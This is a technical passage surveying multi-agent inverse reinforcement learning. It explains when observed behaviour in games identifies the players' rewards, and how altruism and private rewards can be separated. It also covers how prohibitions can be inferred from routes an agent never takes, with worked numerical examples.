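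In the second example, two players can each cooperate or defect, and both always defect. We can't tell from this which game they are playing. It may be a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Or it may be what we can call the no-dilemma game, which has the same rewards except that a player gets 3 less whenever the other cooperates.

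| Player's own move, other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | No-dilemma game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least as much from defecting as from cooperating when the other defects. The last row must therefore be at least as high as the one above it, which is true in both games, but the top two rows can contain any numbers. The games still call for different treatment, because both players would sign a binding agreement to cooperate in the dilemma but refuse one in the no-dilemma game.

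Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with two hunters who do best by choosing the same prey. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. The observer sees them hunt stag together, which shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. Other rewards also fit this observation but produce different equilibria. If each hunter gets 2 when both hunt stag and −1 when both hunt hare, hunting stag is best whatever the other does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Alternatively, a hunter might get 2 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, −1 for hunting stag while the other hunts hare, and −10 if both hunt hare. These rewards add equilibria in which the hunters choose different prey.

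A single agent's reward is also ambiguous, but under any given reward, all of its optimal policies have the same value. Equilibria of the same game can differ in value, as the two original ones do here (3 and 1). Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge an inferred reward by the Nash imitation gap, which is the most any player could gain, under her true reward, by being the only one to depart from the policies that the inferred reward leads to. They also consider admitting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game. That would rule out the distorted hunts, but the observer has usually seen just one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

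### What noisy players add

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses noisily, and the values of her actions are averages over what the other player does. Call a player's actions 1 and 2, and let R(i,j) be her reward when she takes action i and the other player takes action j. She takes action 1 with probability p and the other player does so with probability q. Her average rewards for the two actions are

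$$U_1 = qR(1,1)+(1-q)R(1,2), \qquad U_2 = qR(2,1)+(1-q)R(2,2)$$

The rule for noisily rational choice makes p proportional to e^{U₁/β} and 1 − p proportional to e^{U₂/β}. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p} = q\,[R(1,1)-R(2,1)] + (1-q)\,[R(1,2)-R(2,2)]$$

The observer can calculate the left side from her behaviour if they know β. The right side is her average gain from taking action 1 instead of action 2. The other player has an equation of the same form, so the observer has two equations for eight unknown rewards. Even in a zero-sum game, where the players' rewards are exactly opposed, four unknowns remain.

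In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. With β = 1, both players defect 77.3% of the time. From that rate, the observer can infer only that 0.773 times the first gain plus 0.227 times the second equals 1.23. Gains of 1 and 2 satisfy this equation, but so do gains of 1.59 and 0, or 0 and 5.41.

Noise doesn't help distinguish the two games. Defecting gains 1 or 2 in both, because whether the no-dilemma game takes away 3 depends only on what the other player does. The 3 therefore drops out of every difference on the right-hand side, whatever the other player's policy is. Noise doesn't help identify the stake in matching pennies either, because when both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, both sides of the equation are zero for every stake and every β.

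A player's behaviour can distinguish the dilemma from the no-dilemma game if her move affects what the other player does later. Suppose the other player starts by cooperating and then always copies her previous move, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and defecting for ever is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so she does best to cooperate. In the no-dilemma game, cooperating for ever is worth 0 and defecting for ever is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so she defects. Her choice now reveals how much she values the other's cooperation, because she can bring it about.

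Freihaut and Ramponi derive the equation for games with any number of states. Write μ(a|s) and ν(b|s) for the two players' policies, P for the transition probabilities and V for the first player's value function. Then

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b) = \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{b,s'}\nu(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s')$$

This is the formula that Cao and colleagues found for a single noisy agent, except that the reward on the left is averaged over the other player's actions. V is still ambiguous, as in the single-agent case, and the averaging adds a second ambiguity. An observer can choose any V and any rewards for all but one of the other player's actions, then solve the equation for the rewards for the last action.

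Finding that last reward requires dividing by the probability of the other player's action, so if the action is rare, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples needed increases 16-fold when the probability of the rarest action is halved. The bound also grows with the number of joint actions, which rises exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions per state.

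They use quantal response equilibrium partly because they take it to be unique, so that the observer would not have to work out which equilibrium the players had reached. It is unique in zero-sum games, but other games can have several when there is little noise. In the original hunt, if β is 0.25 for both hunters, they hunt stag nearly always in one equilibrium and about 3% of the time in another. The inference still works because the equations hold at whichever equilibrium the observer saw, but predicting behaviour from the inferred reward requires choosing between the equilibria.

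### Structures that make the reward identifiable

Further assumptions about the reward can make up for the missing equations. If the observer knows that both hunters have the same table of rewards, each hunter's behaviour is evidence about the other's reward. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which the hunters differ only in their noise. In this notation, β is 2 for the first hunter, who hunts stag 78% of the time, and 1 for the second, who does so 89% of the time. Let x be the gain from hunting stag when the other hunter does, and y the gain when the other hunts hare. The two equations are

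$$0.89x+0.11y = 2\log\frac{0.78}{0.22}=2.53, \qquad 0.78x+0.22y=\log\frac{0.89}{0.11}=2.09$$

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ −1, as in the true table, which rules out both distorted hunts. The equations have a single solution only because the hunters behave differently. If they were equally noisy and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be the same. Knowing both gains still doesn't determine the rewards, since a hunter who gets 3 for stag and 0 for hare makes the same choices as one who gets 10 for stag and 7 for hare.

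Another helpful assumption is that rewards are separable, meaning each is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the other player's. Suppose two shops compete for a fixed number of customers, and each poster a shop puts up draws a certain number of them from its rival, whatever the rival puts up. The first shop's choices show only how its own posters compare. Because the first shop loses every customer the rival gains, the rival's choices show how the rival's posters affect it. Together, both shops' choices determine the rewards up to a constant.

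This argument requires zero-sum rewards. In a separable prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gains 1 and the other's cooperation is always worth 3, players still behave as they would if the other's cooperation were worth nothing. Freihaut and Ramponi extend the zero-sum result to games with several states, where the equations also contain the values of later states, as they do for a single agent. Separability is a strong assumption. It fails in matching pennies, and in a separable game with one move, neither player needs to consider the other.

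Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, allow real interaction in zero-sum games but assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ. If the players have m and n actions, the equilibrium gives m − 1 equations for one and n − 1 for the other, all linear in θ. Two players with 20 actions each thus supply 38 equations, far too few for 400 separate payoffs but possibly enough for ten features. The equilibrium determines θ if and only if

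$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}A(\nu)\\ B(\mu)\end{pmatrix}=d$$

Each row of A(ν) is the difference between the average features that one of the first player's actions leads to and those her first action leads to, when the other player follows ν. The rows of B(μ) do the same for the second player. If the rank is lower than d, the feasible set contains every θ that satisfies the equations and has a length within a preset bound. Liao and colleagues estimate the policies from how often each action occurs, then fit θ by least squares. When more than one θ is feasible, they build confidence sets to cover the feasible set.

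Matching pennies fails the condition even when the stake is the only unknown. Against an even opponent, heads and tails lead to the same average features, so the matrix contains only zeros. The stake also stays hidden if the matcher wins 2θ when both coins show heads, wins θ when both show tails, and loses θ when they differ. In an exact equilibrium of this game, both players show heads 40% of the time for every positive θ. If the players are noisy, how far they depart from 40% depends on θ. With β = 1, the matcher shows heads 49% of the time and her opponent 39% if θ is 1, compared with 45% and 38% if θ is 2. The rank is then 1, and the observer can solve for θ.

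Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows β. If β is unknown, the stake is ambiguous again, just as the scale of a single agent's rewards would be. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate θ and β together by assuming that the observer knows the length of θ, which they set to 1. Least squares gives the ratio θ/β, whose length is then 1/β, so the observer can recover β and then θ. They prove that this identifies both if the matrix has full rank and the players don't choose uniformly at random. (The first condition implies the second, because with full rank a reward of length 1 can't make every action equally attractive.) The error in both estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

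However, the observer has to supply the overall size of the rewards. In the one-feature game above, fixing the length of θ at 1 leaves only the reward's sign to learn. When the assumed length is wrong, the estimates of β and of every reward are wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are still right, which is enough to tell what a player cares about most. Virk and colleagues checked this in games with 20 actions per player and eight features, where the true length was 5 and β was 2. The error in the relative weights stayed low as they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times it.

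### Learning enough to play well

Someone playing against an opponent may not need to know the opponent's exact reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who sees it and responds noisily. Their main example is security patrols and poachers. The leader knows her own reward and wants to learn the follower's well enough to choose a good policy. They measure success by how much less she earns against the real follower than she would have if she had known his reward. Getting this loss close to zero requires less than recovering the reward, because she only has to predict how the follower will respond. Lazzati and Metelli likewise judge an inferred reward by what the observer will use it for.

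Watching the follower respond to one fixed policy can fail to achieve even this aim. Bergerault and colleagues prove this with a pair of games that, in the simplest case, amount to matching pennies with a leader. In one game, the follower gets 0.75 for matching the leader's coin and 0.25 for not matching. In the other, these two rewards are swapped. The leader gets 1 whenever the follower shows heads. If the leader plays heads and tails with equal probability, the follower expects the same reward from either choice. He therefore shows heads half the time in both games, and no number of rounds will reveal which reward he has.

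Yet the leader's best policy depends on whether the follower wants to match or to avoid matching. With β = 0.25, if the leader always shows heads, a follower who wants to match shows heads 88% of the time, and one who wants to avoid matching shows heads 12% of the time. The leader earns 0.88 per round if she guesses the follower's aim correctly, 0.12 if she guesses wrong, and 0.5 if she stays with even play.

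The proof shows that for any fixed policy the leader repeats, including even play, there are two follower rewards that produce identical responses but call for opposite policies from her. No method that learns only from these responses can guarantee, with probability above one half, that her loss is below a threshold that depends only on β. At β = 0.25, this threshold is 0.16.

The leader can tell the two kinds of follower apart by varying her policy. If she shows heads 75% of the time, a follower who wants to match shows heads on 73% of rounds and one who wants to mismatch does so on 27%, so a few dozen rounds are enough to distinguish them. This is the game version of Rolland and colleagues' result that watching a demonstrator in different environments narrows down its reward, since the leader's policy is part of the follower's environment.

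When each player has two actions, the follower's responses to any two different leader policies determine both of his gains. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 1, the follower defects 88% of the time against a leader who always cooperates and 73% of the time against one who always defects. The log odds of defecting, about 2 and 1, are his gains from defecting in the two cases. These gains are enough for the leader to predict his response to any other policy. She still can't tell whether he prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. She doesn't need to know that to choose her policy, but she would if she wanted to propose an agreement.

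Bergerault and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing the leader's policies, again assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows β. After each response, the algorithm finds the weights that make all the responses so far most probable, then picks the policy whose response should be most informative about what is still uncertain. The leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The algorithm's guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to his noise.

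They tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5-by-5 grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poacher chooses one of the 23 locations. The poacher's reward is the value of the location, reduced by up to two-thirds depending on how much of it the patrol covers. The algorithm must learn three weights, for value, coverage and the product of the two, from up to 1,600 of the poacher's choices.

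Some of the methods compared watched the poacher respond to an expert patrol that had already solved the game. Over 50 runs, the active algorithm did about as well as the best of these on the original patrol objective, although it had no expert to learn from. On ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas, its inferred reward led to better patrols than theirs did. The active algorithm also did better than leaders who drew a policy at random, whether they kept it or drew a new one every round. The warm-up made little difference.

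A made-up game shows where choosing policies carefully helps most. Only the leader's first action affects the follower. It earns her 1 if he responds with his second action, which he does 88% of the time, for an average of 0.88. Her other actions always earn 0.75, and his responses to them reveal nothing. The active algorithm soon identified the first action as better, while leaders who chose policies at random fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

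These results depend on favourable conditions. In the park, the learner knew which three features mattered and how noisy the poacher was. The measure of loss also counts only the final policy. A real ranger who tests how poachers respond to an unguarded area may lose elephants while she learns, and the guarantee does not limit those losses. Bergerault and colleagues leave open the problem of games with several states, where a policy also affects what happens later.

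### Rewards that are only compatible with behaviour

Most practical methods for larger games look for one reward that explains the players' behaviour, without establishing that it is the true one. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAMQL, which learns a value function for each player that averages over the other players' actions. This averaging treats the other players as part of the environment, so a single-agent IRL method applies. MAMQL then fits a reward on joint actions so that its average matches the averaged reward it has learned. A quantal response equilibrium determines only that average, so MAMQL needs a penalty term to select among the rewards that share it.

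Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a red and a blue agent have 45 moves to collect gems. A gem of an agent's own colour is worth 1, and a purple gem is worth 6, but only when both agents stand on purple gems at once. The second is a cooking game in which both cooks get 10 for each soup either one delivers. In the third, four cars cross a junction, and each gets 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision. They report that MAMQL's agents earned more reward than those of earlier multi-agent methods, and that MAMQL needed less data and recovered the rewards better, often by a factor of two to five or more on these measures.

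With the purple gems, a wrong reward can still fit the red agent's behavior. Suppose each agent is next to a purple gem and the blue one steps onto its gem half the time. The red agent then gets an average reward of 3 for stepping onto the other gem. A reward of 3 for stepping onto a purple gem, whatever the blue agent does, has the same average, so it fits the red agent's choice equally well. If a new partner never goes near purple gems, the true reward for stepping onto one is 0, but an agent trained on the wrong reward will keep doing it. Demonstrations from other situations, where the blue agent behaves differently, may rule out the wrong reward, but an agent's high reward with the original partner doesn't show that they have.

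In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite Freihaut and Ramponi and say they are looking for a compatible reward, not the unique true one. Their method is for animal behaviour, where researchers have a fixed set of recordings and no simulator like the one in which MAMQL tries out policies during training. It assigns rewards to the states the animals reach. For each animal, it estimates the discounted total of each feature that will follow from each action, averaged over the other animals' likely actions. It then adjusts the weights on those features so that the actions the animal took score higher than alternatives drawn at random. This works even for continuous movements, which have infinitely many alternatives.

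In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with discrete actions, MA-UITD did better than the other methods they tested. They also applied it to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both for places and for interactions with the other animal. These inferred rewards depend on the assumption that each animal expected the others to behave as they actually did. If a follower wrongly expects its leader to find food, the error can appear in the results as a reward for being with the leader.

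Zhang and colleagues hope that such rewards will help to interpret brain recordings, since some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received. These recordings could provide evidence that choices can't. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who has just cooperated gets 3 if the other player also cooperated and 0 otherwise, so the other player's cooperation should pleasantly surprise her. In the no-dilemma game she gets 0 either way. A researcher who knew only her choices might pick the no-dilemma reward, which is compatible with all of them, and would then expect no dopamine response to the other player's cooperation.

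## Helping behaviour: separating self-interest from concern for others

Ann holds a heavy door open for the person behind her. She may enjoy holding doors and get a reward of 1 for doing so. Or she may get nothing out of it herself but give a weight of 0.5 to the other person's benefit, which is 2. Holding the door is worth 1 to her either way, so an observer can't tell from this whether she cares about anyone else.

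Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, split a player's reward into a private part and a part that comes from other people. In a group of n players, the reward of player i is

$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

where **a** lists everyone's actions, r is a private reward (they call it intrinsic) and λᵢ is player i's altruism. A player with λ = 0 is selfish. One with λ = 1 gives the average of the others' private rewards as much weight as her own, and one with a negative λ gains when the others lose. The scale goes back to Jack Sawyer, who proposed it in 1966. If two players both have λ = 1, they have the same reward function, and if both have λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

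Each private reward depends only on the state and that player's own action, so Ann can't change Bob's reward at the present step, only the state he will be in next. If she holds the door now, he benefits a moment later when he finds it open. In a game with a single move, altruism would have no effect on behaviour, for the same reason that the other player's cooperation made no difference to choices in the no-dilemma game.

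In earlier work on traffic, *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) and *SocialTraj* (2025) use IRL to estimate how much weight a driver gives to others. Both fix the form of the driver's reward in advance and infer only that weight. Similarly, an observer who assumes that Ann gets nothing from holding doors can estimate her altruism from how she treats one person. If she enjoys holding doors, the estimate will be wrong, and the observer won't be able to tell from the recordings.

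### Why the observer needs a second partner

Suppose Ann chooses noisily with β = 1. Let r be her private reward for holding the door and b the other person's benefit, and ignore discounting. Her log odds of holding the door are then r + λb. Bob has a bad shoulder and gains 2 from an open door. Ann holds it for him 73% of the time, so r + 2λ = 1. Both explanations above satisfy this equation, and so does a third, in which she loves holding doors but would prefer Bob to struggle. Carol, who has no trouble with doors, gains only 1.

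| Explanation | r | λ | Holds for Bob | Holds for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys holding doors | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Cares about others | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Enjoys it, but is spiteful | 2 | −0.5 | 73% | 82% |

Ann's behaviour towards both people gives two equations, which determine r and λ. The observer can learn the benefits from Bob's and Carol's own choices. If Bob, on his own, picks an open door over a closed one 88% of the time, an open door is worth 2 to him. The observer can also compare partners who want the same thing but behave differently. If Dan gains as much as Bob but turns off towards the stairs half the time, Ann can expect to benefit him by only 1.

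Watching Ann with Bob on different days is less useful. If she holds the door more often when he is carrying boxes, she may care about him, or she may get a larger private reward for holding doors for people with boxes. In the model, her private reward can depend on the state in any way, but not on who her partner is.

The same argument extends to games with many states. In a quantal response equilibrium, and with β defined as before (Villin and Dimitrakakis use its inverse), each player's policy satisfies

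$$\beta\log\pi_i(a\mid s) = r_i(s,a)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar r_k(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')-V_i(s)$$

Here r̄ₖ(s) is partner k's average private reward in state s, and Tᵢ gives the transition probabilities averaged over the partners' actions. The altruism term depends on the state but not on player i's action. If Ann has only one partner, an observer can therefore set her λ to zero, add the altruism term to her private reward in each state, and explain her behaviour equally well. If the partner cares about Ann, his private reward needs adjusting too. With a second partner, the altruism term in the same state is different, so one private reward can't replace both terms.

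If the observer already knows everyone's altruism, a single group determines the private rewards only up to potential shaping. Two groups narrow them down if the partners behave differently enough, which can be tested with Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for two environments by treating each set of partners as an environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem shows that even when altruism is unknown, the observer can determine every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant, provided that each agent appears in two groups and the rank condition holds for each agent. This requires only one more agent than the game has players. In a two-player game, for example, Ann, Bob and Carol can form three pairs, so that each of them appears in two.

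The theorem assumes that the observer knows β and that all agents share it. Suppose Bob and Carol are twice as careless as Ann. An open door must then be worth 4 to Bob and 2 to Carol to produce the same choices, and the observer infers that Ann's λ is 0.5 when it is really 0.25. As with the walkers in the corridor, the observer can't put different people's rewards on a common scale from behaviour alone.

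The theorem also needs the partners' private rewards to vary, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume in their proof without saying so. Suppose Bob and Carol want nothing for themselves, but Bob likes Ann to do well and Carol likes her to do badly. They treat her differently, so the rank condition can hold. But nothing Ann does can affect their private rewards, so her altruism never shows in her behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis also consider the ways of compensating for a wrong λ only one at a time, not in combination.

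### Inferring both parts from recordings

The rank condition is hard to check on real recordings, and an observer usually can't decide who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference on whatever groups are available. Their preferred method, the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP), has two stages.

The first stage estimates how each group behaves. It starts from a prior centred on random choice, updates it with the recorded actions, and samples policies that could plausibly have produced those actions.

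The second stage starts with a guess at each agent's private rewards and altruism, which is the same in all of her groups. For each group, PORP draws one of the sampled policies and a value of β. It calculates what each action would be worth to each agent if the guess were right and everyone followed that policy, then applies the choice rule to get a noisily rational response. The mismatch Δ between the policy and this response is the relative entropy that Kasenberg and Scheutz used, summed over states for the agent whose behaviour fits worst. PORP multiplies the guess's probability by e^{−cΔ}, where c reflects how close to rational the observer expects the agents to be. It then changes the guess slightly in the direction that makes it more probable, adds random noise, and repeats. After a warm-up, the guesses approximate the posterior distribution, and their spread indicates how uncertain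 the answer is.

An alternative, the direct reward posterior (DRP), computes a full equilibrium for every guess and calculates how probable the recordings would be under it. DRP took about 103 minutes on one set of test games, compared with six for PORP.

PORP loosens DRP's assumption that agents play a quantal response equilibrium but still depends on it, because it measures departures from a noisily rational response. Villin and Dimitrakakis present PORP as free of the assumption, though they acknowledge that such measures may not capture human irrationality. When they made the prior on private rewards almost flat, the estimates were no better than random guesses.

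### Random games and a kitchen

The demonstrators were all simulated and played quantal response equilibria. The first test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four agents, whose altruism ranged from −5 to 5, and so four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split across the four. The baselines were MAMQL and MAAIRL, a multi-agent version of adversarial IRL. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to the altruism model and gave them the true β, but recordings from only one group. In the altruism column below, 1 is the squared error expected from random guessing.

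| Method | Groups | Error in altruism | Error in private rewards, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP | 4 | 0.024 | 1 |
| PORP | 1 | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 23 |
| MAAIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 24 |

PORP with four groups was typically off by about 0.6 and MAMQL by about 3.8, assuming random guesses are spread evenly over the scale from −5 to 5. DRP did surprisingly well with one group, although altruism can't in theory be identified from a single group. Presumably its prior happened to favour rewards close to the true ones. DRP was much less reliable in games with four players.

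The second test was a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, with three chefs who worked in pairs. The first chef got a reward of 1 for delivering a soup, the third got 1 for cooking one, and the second got a reward for both. Chefs could pass each other ingredients or block the pot. Their altruism values were between −0.25 and 0, so every demonstration came from a chef who was selfish or slightly spiteful.

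Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that combined the inferred private rewards using a λ they chose, from −8 to 8. The other chef pursued his own true private reward. They compared his performance with what it would have been beside a partner that knew the true rewards. PORP's error on this measure was 0.025 with recordings from all three pairs and 0.330 with recordings from one. With all three, the AI partner was about as helpful or obstructive as intended across the whole range of λ. MAMQL's error was 0.450, and copying the demonstrated behaviour gave 0.548. Most of PORP's advantage over MAMQL therefore came from having recordings of more pairs of chefs.

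The chef did no better, and sometimes did worse, as the intended altruism of MAMQL's partner increased. Suppose a chef stands by the pot to annoy his colleague, and the observer concludes that he enjoys standing there. An AI partner built to be kind to him would keep the spot free and neglect the soup. A higher λ makes this mistake worse because the partner tries harder to give the chef something he doesn't want.

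It is less clear whether PORP could tell a spiteful chef from a selfish one. Its error in estimating altruism in the kitchen was 0.008 on the rescaled measure. If random guessing again means guessing between −5 and 5, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as large as the whole range of the chefs' altruism.

### Norms, affection and hope of return

Suppose Ann holds doors because everyone in her building is expected to. The rule applies no matter who is behind her, so she treats Bob and Carol alike, and the model infers a private reward and no altruism. The model can therefore distinguish obeying this norm from caring about others, but not from enjoying holding doors. An AI partner designed to please Ann would give her more doors to hold, which would not please her if she is only following a rule. An observer could distinguish the norm from enjoyment by checking whether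 people frown at those who let the door go, and whether Ann still holds it in a building where nobody else does. Whether everyone else in her own building holds doors is also evidence, but using it requires methods that infer a community's shared rules.

Norms that depend on need are harder to separate from altruism, because they also make people help more when the benefit is larger. Santamaria and Rosenbaum (2011), in *Etiquette and Effort*, found that people hold a door when they expect this to reduce both people's total effort. They recorded 148 people at a busy door, according to The Guardian's *A question of etiquette*. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, someone who minimises total effort has λ = 1. But a rule of holding the door for anyone close behind could produce much the same behaviour. Rosenbaum accepts in the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice* that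 social codes are part of the explanation.

An altruist can also look like someone following a rule. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's private rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) instead trained agents to judge other agents' outcomes by a model of their own reward, and these agents learned to cooperate in three simulated social dilemmas. If Ann judges this way and an open door is worth 1 to her, she assumes it is worth 1 to Bob and to Carol. With a λ of 0.5, she holds the door for each of them 62% of the time, and the model infers a private reward of 0.5 and no altruism. An observer could distinguish altruism from rule-following by telling Ann about Bob's shoulder and seeing whether she holds the door for him more often.

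Affection violates the assumption that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone. Suppose Ann gets nothing from holding doors, gives her friend Bob's benefit a weight of 0.5 and doesn't care about Carol. She holds the door for Bob 73% of the time and for Carol 50%. The model can fit this exactly with r = −1 and λ = 1, but these values wrongly imply that Ann dislikes holding doors and cares about everyone as much as herself. Observing her with a stranger who has a bad shoulder would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that she will hold the door for him 73% of the time and she does so only half the time.

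The model can recognise hope of return as self-interest if the states record who has helped whom and the observed behaviour includes the returned favours. Bob's future help is then part of the value of the states Ann's action leads to. But if Bob repays her where the observer can't see, her extra help for him looks like altruism, because he is also the one who gains more from it. It would help to watch her when she knows she won't see him again, or to let her help him anonymously.

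In *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) used anonymity to separate self-interest from concern for others in real people. Participants divided money between themselves and named partners, and only one of their decisions counted. In the anonymous version, neither person learned which one, so a friend couldn't tell what there was to repay. Affection increased giving to friends by 52% relative to random strangers. The prospect of future interaction added another 24% when giving increased the pair's total.

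## Routes an agent never takes: inferring a prohibition

A courier cycles from a depot to a hospital ten times. He takes the high street on six trips and crosses the market square on four. He never cuts through the covered arcade or goes over the hill. Whether an observer can infer a prohibition from these omissions depends on how often the courier would have gone each way if nothing had stopped him.

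To work that out, the observer needs to know the courier's reward. Suppose each minute on the road lowers his reward by 1 and he chooses noisily with β = 1. The hill route takes 3.9 minutes longer than the high street, and e^{−3.9} = 0.02, so a courier who was free to go anywhere would take the hill route one-fiftieth as often as the high street. The same calculation for each route gives the shares below.

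| Route | Expected share with no ban | Trips observed |
|---|---|---|
| High street | 50% | 6 |
| Market square | 29% | 4 |
| Arcade, then the alley | 12% | 0 |
| Arcade, then the yard | 8% | 0 |
| Hill | 1% | 0 |

A courier who is free to use the arcade does so on 20% of trips. If the trips are independent, the probability that he makes ten in a row without using it is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. A courier who obeys a ban never uses it, so ten trips without the arcade are about 9 times as likely under a ban. A courier who is free to use the hill does so on only 1% of trips. The probability of ten trips without it is therefore 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, and a ban makes them only 1.1 times as likely. A ratio of 100 to 1 would take 21 trips without the arcade or 459 without the hill.

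The observer still has to combine these odds with what they believed beforehand. If one street in 20 is closed to bicycles, the odds start at 19 to 1 against a ban on the arcade, and after the ten trips the probability of a ban is about a third. The observer also needs the right reward to calculate the odds. If the courier likes to stop for coffee on the other routes, he might take the arcade on only 1% of trips even if it were allowed. An observer who didn't know about the coffee would calculate that the ten trips favor a ban by 9 to 1, when the correct figure is 1.1 to 1.

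### From one omission to a set of constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The observer knows the environment, the reward and some recorded trips, and looks for the set of constraints C that makes those trips most probable. A constraint can rule out a state (being in the arcade), an action (turning left) or a feature (any cobbled street).

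Write R(ξ) for the total reward of a trip ξ. With β = 1, a noisily rational agent that respects C makes the trip with probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ respects }C}e^{R(\xi')}$$

if the trip respects C, and with probability zero otherwise. The probability of N independent trips is the product of N such terms. The numerators don't depend on C, so the best constraints are those that make Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out any recorded trip. Let p be the share of an unconstrained agent's trips that would break C. Adding C then multiplies Z by 1 − p, which gives

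$$\frac{P(\text{recordings}\mid C)}{P(\text{recordings}\mid \text{no constraints})}=\frac{1}{(1-p)^N}$$

For the arcade, p is 0.2 and N is 10, and the ratio is the 9 to 1 calculated above.

Like MOCI, which looked for states that nobody visits, this search needs a limit to keep it from forbidding everything the courier didn't do. Scobee and Sastry considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets of constraints, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially. They instead added constraints one at a time, each ruling out a single state, action or feature. At each step, the algorithm picks the constraint that rules out the largest share of the remaining expected trips without ruling out any recorded trip.

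In the example, it forbids the arcade first, which removes 20%, more than the alley (12%), the yard (8%) or the hill (1%). It then recalculates the shares, giving 62.5% for the high street, 36.25% for the market and 1.25% for the hill. Forbidding the alley or the yard as well would remove no more routes, because every route through either one also uses the arcade.

In a larger environment, the algorithm finds these shares by following the unconstrained agent's probabilities forward in time and tracking the fraction of trips that have included each state, action or feature at least once. It must count trips rather than visits, because a trip that passes through the arcade twice should count only once.

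Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination. After two steps, the chosen constraints cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover. This guaranteed share falls to 70% after three steps and never drops below 63%.

### When to stop

The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely bring the model's predictions closer to the recordings. It measures the gap by relative entropy, and each new constraint must reduce it by at least a threshold, which was 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's main experiments. If the current model expects an unused option on a fraction p of trips, forbidding that option makes every recorded trip more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so the gap shrinks by −log(1 − p). With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore forbids an unused option only if the model expects it on more than 9.5% of trips. It forbids the arcade, which would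 reduce the gap by 0.22, but not the hill, which would reduce it by 0.013.

Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because, unlike the probability of the recordings, it doesn't depend on how many recordings there are. But the strength of the evidence does. A thousand trips without the hill route would favour a ban on it by about 290,000 to 1, yet the algorithm would still not infer the ban. After a single trip along the high street, it would infer bans on both the market and the arcade, although a courier free to go anywhere would take the high street half the time.

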